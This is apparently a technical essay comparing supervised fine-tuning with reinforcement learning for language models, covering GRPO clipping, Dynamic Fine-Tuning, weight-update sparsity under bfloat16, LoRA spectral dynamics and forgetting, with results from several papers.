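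Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average score was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. Clipping with ε = 0.2 raised the average to 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version that used a KL penalty instead. The experiments used small networks to control simulated bodies, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models.

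GRPO uses the same clipping. At the first step on a batch, the current model and the sampling model are identical, so ρ is 1 for every token and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. DeepSeekMath used only one step per batch, so clipping had no effect on its training run. Lambert says one to four steps are common.

Clipping restricts rare tokens more tightly in absolute terms. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that raises it. The model can therefore be slower to learn a useful step it seldom takes. Some newer runs use a higher upper limit for this reason. Woodward and colleagues used 0.2 below and 0.28 above, and report that this was enough to keep the model's choices varied without a KL penalty.

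### When each signal stops pushing

The supervised push on a single label shrinks as the model approaches certainty. If the model gives B a probability of 0.99, the push on B is only 0.01, and it never quite reaches zero. Over many texts, the average push on a token is its actual frequency minus its predicted probability. Suppose that half of all texts continue with B and half with C. The average push is then

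(0, 0.5, 0.5) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, +0.3, +0.4)

and it vanishes only when the model's probabilities are exactly 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Individual texts still push in opposite directions at that point, but they cancel out.

When all the answers the model gives earn the same reward, the average change in the weights is zero. If B and C both earn 1, this is true whether the probabilities of A, B and C are (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.9, 0.1) or (0, 1, 0). The reward alone does not determine how the model should divide its probability among equally good answers.

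Reward training depends on the model producing a better answer itself, so it also gives no push when all the answers are equally bad. If only B earns a reward and the model always writes A, it gets 0 every time and receives no push. If it writes B with a probability of 0.001, the average push on B is about 0.001, and most batches will contain no B. The supervised push on B would be 0.999, because supervised training pushes hardest on text to which the model gives a low probability.

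Confidence weakens both kinds of update. RRV and colleagues calculate how much a sampled token's probability changes after one policy-gradient step. For a token with probability 0.99, the change is roughly 0.0001 times the product of the learning rate and the advantage. For one of two equally likely tokens, it is 0.25 times that product, about 2,500 times as large. A model that is nearly certain of one continuation is therefore slow to shift probability away from it, even when the grader gives it a low score.

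### The "loss" printed during reinforcement learning

Software for training neural networks minimizes a loss, so programmers construct one to run a policy-gradient method. It is usually minus the advantage times the probability ratio, or minus the advantage times the log-probability, averaged over the batch. Its gradient at the current weights is minus the policy gradient, so a gradient descent step on this loss moves the weights in the direction of the policy gradient. The program prints the value during training and labels it "loss".

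In GRPO, the value of the loss means very little. At the first step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so without a KL penalty the printed loss is minus the mean advantage of the group. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the loss is 0 whether two or seven of the eight rollouts are correct. The gradient is not zero in either case, because the correct and wrong rollouts contain different tokens.

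Lowering the printed loss on a fixed batch can even do harm. With the log-probability version, a wrong rollout contributes its log-probability times 0.58, which falls without limit as that rollout becomes less likely. Training could push the loss towards minus infinity by making one wrong answer impossible, while the model produced another wrong answer instead. OpenAI warns in its tutorial that performance usually collapses when this kind of loss becomes very low, and advises looking only at the average reward.

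Supervised loss on a fixed text can be compared across training steps, but the loss printed during GRPO training can't, because each batch contains new rollouts from a changed model and GRPO centres their advantages on zero each time.

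## The view that reward and loss drive the same update

In the three-token example, the average reward push was exactly 0.2 times the supervised push, because the model wrote the rewarded token B one time in five. Suppose the grader now pays 5 for B instead of 1. The average push becomes

0.2 × 5 × (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1) = (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1)

which is the supervised push. Supervised training on B therefore makes the same average update as reinforcement learning with a reward of one divided by B's probability. Some researchers conclude that the loss and the reward are a single training signal, and that SFT and reinforcement learning differ only in how much weight they put on which answers.

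### Supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive this result for complete answers. Let y* be the reference answer to a prompt x, and let 1[y = y*] be a number that equals 1 if y is exactly that answer and 0 otherwise. SFT moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(y* | x) = Σ 1[y = y*] ∇ log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers, and every term except one is zero. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y | x) gives

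Σ π(y | x) × (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

A sum weighted by π(y | x) is an average over the model's own answers, so this is a policy gradient. Its reward is 1 for a word-for-word copy of the reference answer and 0 for anything else, divided by the probability of that answer. *GFT* (Gan, Pan et al., 2026) starts from the same formula.

The derivation is exact for any model and any reference answer, as long as the model gives the answer a probability above zero, which softmax guarantees. However, the two methods have the same gradient but different objectives. The factor 1/π changes as the model learns, but the derivation treats it as a constant at each step. Otherwise, the average reward would always be π × 1/π = 1, and there would be nothing to maximise. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same reservation about its own version of the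 formula.

The strongest support for this view comes from rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). In RFT, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model is trained on the rest with ordinary SFT. A correct answer gets a weight of 1 and a wrong answer a weight of 0, as in REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. While the answers come from the current model, the two methods update it in the same direction on each prompt, and RFT can reasonably be called either supervised or reinforcement learning. The updates differ once RFT takes many steps on the same stored answers, because those answers then come from an older version of the model.

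*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats SFT as a policy gradient with a baseline of zero, and replaces the zero with the model's current probability of solving the question. A reference answer gets a weight of 0.9 if the model solves the question one time in ten, and 0.1 if it solves it nine times in ten.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's tendency to generalise poorly to the factor 1/π. This factor is very large when the model assigns a low probability to a reference answer, and they argue that the resulting gradients are too large and make the model overfit to rare texts. Gan and colleagues call this "gradient explosion".

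That description is too strong. The factor is large, but the model would sample the answer correspondingly rarely, so the two cancel in the average. The supervised push on a correct token's raw score is one minus the token's probability, which is never more than 1. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes unbounded variance to the factor, but that variance would arise only if training software sampled answers from the model until the reference answer appeared, and SFT instead reads the reference answer from a file.

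Compared with a plain reward of 1 or 0, SFT puts far more weight on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Li and colleagues explain why this can help or hurt. An unlikely token may carry something the model needs to learn, or it may be an arbitrary choice of words or an error, and SFT weights it equally heavily in all these cases.

The remedy of Wu and colleagues, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the probability of that token:

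L = −Σ [pₜ] log pₜ

Here pₜ is the model's probability for the reference token at position t, and the software treats the number in square brackets as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient of log p is ∇p / p, so multiplying it by p leaves ∇p. DFT therefore follows the gradient of each reference token's probability, while SFT follows the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. In the three-token example, the push becomes 0.2 × (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1) = (−0.14, +0.16, −0.02), the same as the average push from the reward.

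The DFT push on the correct token is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to about 0.001 when p is 0.001, where it is a thousandth of the supervised push. DFT therefore trains the model mainly on tokens with intermediate probabilities, and very unlikely tokens have little effect.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

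| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

On some hard benchmarks, SFT made a model worse while DFT improved it. The smaller Qwen model scored 15.9 per cent on Olympiad Bench before training, 12.6 after SFT and 27.1 after DFT. DFT did better at all four learning rates tested, so a poorly chosen rate does not explain the gap. Scores also depended heavily on the quality of the training text. When trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions that a program had checked, the same model scored 29.2 per cent after SFT and 38.2 after DFT.

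They also applied DFT to the model's own correct answers, as in RFT. The smaller Qwen model wrote four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and about 140,000 of the answers were correct. Trained on these correct answers, the model averaged 24.0 per cent with ordinary RFT and 35.4 with DFT, compared with 28.7 for PPO and 32.0 for GRPO. The GRPO run used groups of only four rollouts, so it may not show GRPO at its best.

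DFT does badly when the model has to learn new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. The formula p(1 − p) predicts this, because a model that does not know a fact gives the right answer a low probability, so DFT hardly trains on it.

Two further results give reason to doubt that DFT's success proves the theory behind it. The derivation concerns whole answers, but when Wu and colleagues weighted each answer by its full probability, the smaller Qwen model scored 15.8 per cent, no better than before training, because such probabilities are so small that the loss almost vanishes. Only the version that weights each token separately worked well, and it corresponds to a different problem, in which the model chooses one token at a time, each after a correct beginning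 that someone else wrote.

The equivalence also does not determine which correction to make. DFT gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* starts from the same formula but gives less weight to questions the model can already solve. The two methods do not strictly contradict each other, since one weights tokens and the other weights questions, but it is hard to see how the formula alone could justify both.

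Later comparisons found a smaller benefit from DFT. Gan and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on the same collection of problems and tested it on six benchmarks, most of which Wu and colleagues had not used. The model's scores averaged 46.8 per cent with SFT, 49.7 with DFT and 49.4 with GRPO, so DFT led SFT by about 3 points, compared with nearly 14 in the original experiment.

Their own method, Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), averaged 54.9. For each question, GFT collects a group of eight answers: one from the dataset, three from a larger model and four from the model in training. It grades all eight and computes advantages as GRPO does. No reweighting of SFT on reference answers can supply these advantages. GFT also applies DFT's weighting, but only to tokens whose probability is below a threshold, and the other tokens keep their full SFT weight. When Gan and colleagues removed the group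 advantages, accuracy fell most on the hardest benchmark, and when they removed the weighting, training became unstable.

### What the equivalence leaves out

The formula contains an average over answers from the model, but SFT never samples any. In SFT, the model predicts each token from a beginning taken from the reference text. In reinforcement learning, it also has to continue from beginnings it wrote itself, including those with mistakes, and it is trained on what it writes next. Li and colleagues point out that rewriting the average over tokens does not change which beginnings the model is trained on. An algebraic identity about one reference answer therefore does not describe the situations in which the model learns.

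The reward in the formula is also never negative. GRPO directly lowers the probability of wrong rollouts, whereas SFT lowers the probability of all answers other than the training example, right or wrong, only as a side effect. Multiplying the supervised update by a non-negative weight, as DFT does, can weaken or strengthen the update but cannot reverse it, as Li and colleagues prove.

The most important omission concerns answers that the model would almost never write. Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. The formula balances this with a reward of five billion, which makes the updates equal when averaged over an unlimited number of samples. But a real reinforcement-learning run with a few thousand rollouts would almost certainly never sample the answer,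 so the update from this reward would be zero. SFT makes the full update on the first step because the dataset supplies information that the model could not find by sampling.

This is all consistent with the formula, but it shows that the choice of answers and weights, which is only a detail in the formula, can determine whether a model learns anything.

### The objection from the weights

In a study of published models, reinforcement learning left far more weights unchanged than SFT did, whereas one might expect similar changes if reward and loss drove the same update. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights were unchanged, to within a tolerance of 0.00001. After SFT, only 6 to 15 per cent were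 unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no SFT and more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged.

The changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. To test whether the other weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with those weights frozen. The new models scored slightly higher than the originals, and more than 90 per cent of their weights matched the originals to within the same tolerance.

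Their control experiments make it doubtful that the reward was the reason most weights stayed unchanged. RFT, which uses the supervised loss, left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged in one model. DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning, left only about 7 per cent unchanged when the model had not first had SFT on similar text. They conclude that the main cause is how close the training text is to what the model would already write. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping made almost no difference: 68.8 per cent of the weights stayed unchanged, compared with 69.8 per cent when both were used.

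In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights using a tolerance proportional to each weight's size. A fixed tolerance can miss real changes in small weights because the models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. With the proportional tolerance, 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after SFT. The contrast was still large, though some of the reinforcement-learning figures were well below the earlier ones.

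### Why rounding hides most of the changes

Much of the contrast comes from the same number format, bfloat16, in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears in rounding. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales gradients so that a weight typically moves by about the learning rate per step, whether its gradient is large or small. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest change that survives rounding is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, the weight needs roughly 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

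Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this in GRPO runs on five models. About 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. The small updates add up in a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, which training software usually keeps. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that, in a model with 30 billion weights, fewer than 1 per cent of the bfloat16 values changed between consecutive synchronisations, while more than 99.4 per cent of the 32-bit values did.

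Two experiments support the same conclusion. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which 32-bit storage mostly removed the sparsity but did not improve the model's performance. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, notes that a report of equal performance in the two formats gave no figures. The evidence that the hidden changes exist is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much they matter.

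The learning rate matters here because developers rarely use the same one for SFT and reinforcement learning. In their DFT experiments, Wu and colleagues used 0.00005 for SFT on most models and 0.000001, which is 50 times lower, for PPO and GRPO. A comparison between published models therefore mixes the effect of the training signal with that of much smaller steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005, so developers cannot simply raise its rate to match SFT's.

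### Singular directions

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, but argue that it also reflects a real effect involving the singular directions of the weight matrices.

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and it can be broken down into separate channels. Each channel detects one pattern in the input, multiplies its strength by a fixed factor, and adds a corresponding pattern to the output. The input and output patterns are the singular directions, and the factor is the singular value. If a matrix has two channels with factors of 10 and 0.1, an input that contains both patterns equally produces almost entirely the first channel's output pattern. The channels with the largest factors are the principal ones, and changing them tends to alter the network's behaviour most.

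Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left the principal directions and singular values almost unchanged, while SFT rotated the directions and changed the values considerably more. The same difference appeared in two models trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base to similar mathematics scores. The researchers then identified the individual weights that contribute most to the principal channels. Reinforcement learning had changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often.

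They also restricted which weights could change during training. Reinforcement learning made the slowest progress when only the half of the weights most important to the principal channels could change. When training was limited to the other half plus the small weights, about 70 per cent of the total, the run closely followed unrestricted training.

Rounding is a simpler explanation for some of the evidence. A small weight needs a smaller step to cross a rounding boundary, so visible changes will appear in small weights even if training moves all weights equally. This could also account for part of the agreement that Zhu and colleagues found between five runs with different data and algorithms, since all five started from the same model and so had the same small weights. The changed weights in those runs had an overlap of about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 by chance.

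In their most direct test, Zhu and colleagues rotated the matrices in two layers without changing what the network computes. The overlap between the resulting updates and those from a run on the original network fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They take this as proof that the structure of the pretrained matrices steers the updates. But rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so an explanation based on rounding would predict the same result.

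Rounding explains the measurements of singular directions less easily, but step size may still explain them. Zhu and colleagues prove that the principal directions cannot rotate by more than the size of the total change in the matrix divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values. Small changes therefore preserve the principal directions, whether reward or supervised loss produced them.

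Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, provide separate evidence that the principal directions matter. In models that had undergone SFT on mathematics, they undid the part of the update that acted on the principal input directions, with no further training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose by 2.85 points on mathematics and 2.26 on other tasks. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the gains were 2.41 and 1.52 points. So SFT makes some changes in these directions that lower scores, and some of these changes may contribute to forgetting. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that training with a reward would have avoided them.

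The finding is more modest than the original counts suggested. Reinforcement learning as developers practise it changes nearly all the weights, though mostly by amounts too small to show up in bfloat16, and it alters their principal directions less than SFT does. The comparisons do not establish that the reward causes these differences, because the learning rate and the source of the text usually differ too.

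### From SFT to GRPO one step at a time

A better test would change one ingredient at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, did this with four training methods:

| Method | Source of the answers | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Dataset | 1 | none present |
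| RFT | Model, sampled in advance | 1 | 0 |
| RFT with a baseline | The same samples as RFT | 1 − mean reward | −mean reward |
| GRPO | Model, sampled during training | positive advantage | negative advantage |

If two of eight answers are correct, RFT trains on those two with a weight of 1 and ignores the other six. With the baseline, the two correct answers have a weight of +0.75 and the six wrong ones have −0.25. The last step, to GRPO, adds fresh sampling, clipping and a fixed length normalisation, but no KL penalty.

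The eight models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion weights. Liu and colleagues trained them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, which has harder problems. They used four learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.005, and kept the prompts, optimizer settings and batch size the same for all four methods.

All the runs used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds a trainable matrix made from two thin ones:

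W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

The rank r limits the added matrix to r singular directions. Here r was 16 and α, which only sets the scale, was 32. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, training then involves about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The added matrix contains everything that training changed, so its singular directions show directly what each method did.

Liu and colleagues tracked two properties. The effective rank measures how evenly the update uses its 16 channels. It is computed from the squared singular values, expressed as shares of their total:

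effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ)

The effective rank is 16 if all 16 shares are equal, but 1.4 if one channel has 90 per cent and another has the remaining 10. The second property is how quickly the singular directions turn, measured by the overlap between the directions at step 5 and those at later steps.

The four methods split by whether they used a baseline. Under GRPO and RFT with a baseline, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate, so the update became concentrated in fewer channels. Under SFT and plain RFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at intermediate rates it began to rise after about 25 steps. At low learning rates, the directions also turned much faster under the two methods with a baseline, and this gap narrowed as the rate increased. The results were similar on both sets of problems and when Liu and colleagues set A rather than B to zero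 at the start of training.

The contrast appeared when Liu and colleagues subtracted the baseline while keeping the same stored answers. These patterns changed little when they replaced the dataset's answers with the model's own (the step from SFT to RFT) or when they moved to online sampling in the last step.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because that proof requires answers from the current model, and the stored answers came from the model before training. On stored answers, subtracting the mean changes the average update and brings in the wrong answers that RFT discards. With fresh samples, a baseline mainly changes the noise in the updates, which can still affect a run because Adam responds to noise. Liu and colleagues did not include a method with fresh samples and no baseline, so their experiment shows that a baseline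 is enough to make RFT resemble GRPO in these respects, but not that GRPO without one would resemble SFT.

They explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model in which each group has two answers. Some of the training signal is common to both answers, for example because they share a prompt, and some distinguishes them. Subtracting the group mean cancels most of the common part. For example, if the common features had a correlation of 0.8 within a pair and the distinguishing features had a correlation of −0.5, the subtraction would keep 18 per cent of the common part and 70 per cent of the distinguishing part.

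The common part normally keeps successive updates pointing in similar directions, so their direction changes faster without it. Noise in the gradient spreads the update over more channels, and this effect grows with the square of the learning rate. The baseline reduces this spreading relative to the concentrating effect of learning. In the simplified model, the baseline also makes a low learning rate preferable, because it removes the common part, where each step makes the most progress for a given amount of noise.

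The accuracy figures fit that last prediction. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, SFT reached 43.0 per cent at a learning rate of 0.00005 and 42.7 per cent at 0.0005. GRPO fell from 42.4 per cent at the lower rate to 0.2 per cent at the higher one. If baselines force developers to use small steps, they may also indirectly cause the sparsity in bfloat16, though nobody has tested that link.

Liu and colleagues then adjusted the optimizer to encourage the update pattern that seemed to suit each method. For SFT, they spread the whole update more evenly over its channels. For GRPO, they spread only the part that pointed in new directions. On the same model and problems, the SFT score rose from 43.0 to 45.7 per cent and the GRPO score from 42.4 to 47.7, although the GRPO scores varied by several points between runs. The adjusted GRPO had the highest average in six of eight settings.

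This experiment partly supports the view that reward and loss drive the same update. RFT selects its answers by reward, yet its updates behave like those of SFT, so using a reward does not by itself produce a different kind of learning. The methods diverge when some answers get a negative weight, which the formula of Wu and colleagues does not allow. A defensible version of the view is that SFT and reinforcement learning both sum weighted gradients of log-probabilities, and that the effect of the update depends heavily on whether the weights are all positive or centred on zero.

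The evidence for this version comes from models with at most 7 billion weights, trained with LoRA on mathematics problems that a program can grade. This evidence also seems to conflict with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that RFT resembled reinforcement learning and not SFT. Both results can be correct, because Mukherjee and colleagues counted changed weights in full fine-tuning, while Liu and colleagues measured the shape of a LoRA update. The baseline may determine how an update spreads over its channels, while the source of the text may matter more for how far the weights move.

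## The view that what matters is who wrote the training text

SFT usually trains a model on answers that somebody else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it wrote itself. Many researchers think who wrote the answers matters more than whether the training signal is a loss or a reward. An older argument for this view is about mistakes that build up when the model is in use, and a newer one is about forgetting.

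### Compounding errors

The older argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to drive a car or play a game by copying an expert's recorded actions. The recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. After a mistake, the program may face a situation the expert never met, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets. If J is the total expected cost, then

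J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T is there because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

Some tasks do produce this quadratic growth. In one example, each output in a sequence is yes or no and should repeat the previous one, and the learner copies wrongly one time in a thousand. If someone corrects every output before the next step, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 steps. Without corrections, one slip makes all later outputs wrong until another slip reverses it, and the average rises to 4.7. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the uncorrected average to 17.7, nearly four times as high.

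Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, which runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, adds these examples to the dataset, and trains again. The extra penalty is then at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one mistake can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger trains with a supervised loss and no reward on situations that the learner itself produced, so learning from one's own behaviour does not require reinforcement learning.

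Jiang and colleagues apply the argument to language models. They regard SFT as a form of imitation learning with the same weakness, because a model trained only on correct solutions has had little practice at continuing after an arithmetic mistake.

Quadratic growth is a worst case, though. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a guarantee for imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation,

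D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the learner's distribution over whole sequences differs from the expert's. n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. The older analysis counted errors step by step, whereas the logarithmic losses of the steps add up to the loss of the whole sequence. The bound can hold only if the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose, and human writers do not always continue a text in the same way. SFT may therefore still suffer from compounding errors, but the bound shows that length alone need not cause them.

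### RL's Razor

The newer argument concerns catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. For SFT, they used mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers written by GPT-4o, keeping only those with the correct final answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming).

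A model can forget less by learning less, whatever the training method, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. The learning rates overlapped, from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for GRPO, so this comparison avoids much of the problem with the earlier comparisons of weights. Models trained with GRPO improved on the new tasks with almost no change on the six benchmarks. Those trained with SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing old abilities, most steeply in mathematics. SFT showed the same trade-off on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion weights.

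To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so many different policies achieve perfect accuracy. They trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, then on the digits alone, and measured how much its clothing recognition declined. The SFT labels followed arbitrary rules, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

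For every method, forgetting followed the same curve as a function of KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. This divergence is averaged over inputs from the new task only, so the prediction needs no data from old tasks. A quadratic curve had an R² of 0.96 in the toy task, accounting for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and 0.71 in the language models. In the toy task, measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. KL in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), reached 0.93, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction.

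If KL determines forgetting, SFT should also preserve old abilities when its text keeps KL small. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each digit, which always-correct distribution of labels was closest to the starting model, and drew the SFT labels from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning.

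They then compared four methods on the chemistry questions to see which ingredient of reinforcement learning keeps KL small:

| Method | Source of the answers | Uses wrong answers | KL and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Current model | No | Low |
| SFT | Outside model | No | High |
| SimPO | Outside models | Yes | High |

REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones is rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) with fresh samples, so both methods learn only from correct answers. SimPO trains on pairs of correct and wrong answers, and its loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. The methods divide by where their answers come from, not by whether they use wrong ones.

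The similarity between GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE is expected, since on fresh answers they differ mainly in noise and in how they weight prompts. The comparison with SimPO is more informative, but SimPO's loss differs from GRPO's in other ways too, and the experiment covered only one task and one small model.

### The theorem on three tokens

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why training on a model's own answers should keep KL small. Their argument starts from the lemma that if one samples answers from a model and discards the wrong ones, the rest follow the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model.

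In the three-token example, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose B and C are both correct. Filtering removes A and leaves B with two thirds and C with one third. Other always-correct policies lie further away:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | KL(π ‖ π₀) in nats |
|---|---|
| 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 1.20 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.26 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1.61 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2.30 |

SFT on text that always contains C would lead towards the last row.

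According to the theorem, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) among the always-correct policies the model can represent. The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first filters the current policy's answers to give a target distribution q, and the second fits the policy to q as closely as possible.

A complete fit would take the three-token model to two thirds and one third in a single round. An actual policy-gradient update takes only a small step in that direction:

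0.3 × [(0, 0.67, 0.33) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)] = (−0.21, +0.14, +0.07)

This is the average push calculated earlier for two correct answers. The ratio of B's probability to C's would stay at 2 to 1 only if both scores rose equally, but B's score rises twice as fast, so the ratio increases. If training continued towards the same q, later steps would restore the ratio. Policy-gradient training instead samples from the changed policy, so the next q already contains the higher ratio, and the ratio keeps rising.

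For very small steps on the raw scores, the equations have an exact solution. When the model reaches 99 per cent accuracy, B has a probability of 0.925 and C has 0.065, a ratio of about 14 to 1. In the limit, B has all the probability, and the KL divergence is 1.61 nats instead of the minimum of 1.20.

The theorem's regularity conditions exclude this outcome. They require the fit after each round of filtering to be exact, or its errors to have a finite sum over the whole run. Small gradient steps do not ensure either. The conditions also require the policies to form an exponential family, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally do so. Finally, every policy must give every answer a positive probability. No such policy is always correct, so the theorem can hold only in the limit.

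A weaker claim is still true. Policy-gradient training favours correct answers that the model already writes often, and in the example it keeps the model closer to the starting model than SFT on text that always contains C does.

### Selective updates

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain the lower forgetting differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which processes images as well as text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1 to 40.1 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 54.2. The learning rate for SFT was ten times that for GRPO, which may account for some of the gap.

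The paper first tested two other explanations. Removing the KL penalty lowered GRPO's average accuracy from 60.0 to 59.5 per cent, although training became unstable and needed several restarts. Without written reasoning, accuracy was 59.4 per cent. Neither feature could therefore be the main protection against forgetting.

Lai and colleagues attribute the protection to "selective" updates. GRPO makes no update when all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, so it doesn't change the weights where the model's behaviour is already stable, and it learns mainly from problems within the model's reach. SFT trains the model towards the reference answer even when the model has already learnt it or the problem is far too hard, and these updates can disturb older knowledge. They describe their account as "empirically motivated instead of formally proven".

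Shenfeld and colleagues take this to be a claim about learning from wrong answers, and reply that 1–0 REINFORCE forgets little without them. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, take it to be a claim about a particular way of computing advantages, and reply with a similar experiment. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B show the gain on the new task, followed by the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points:

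| New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
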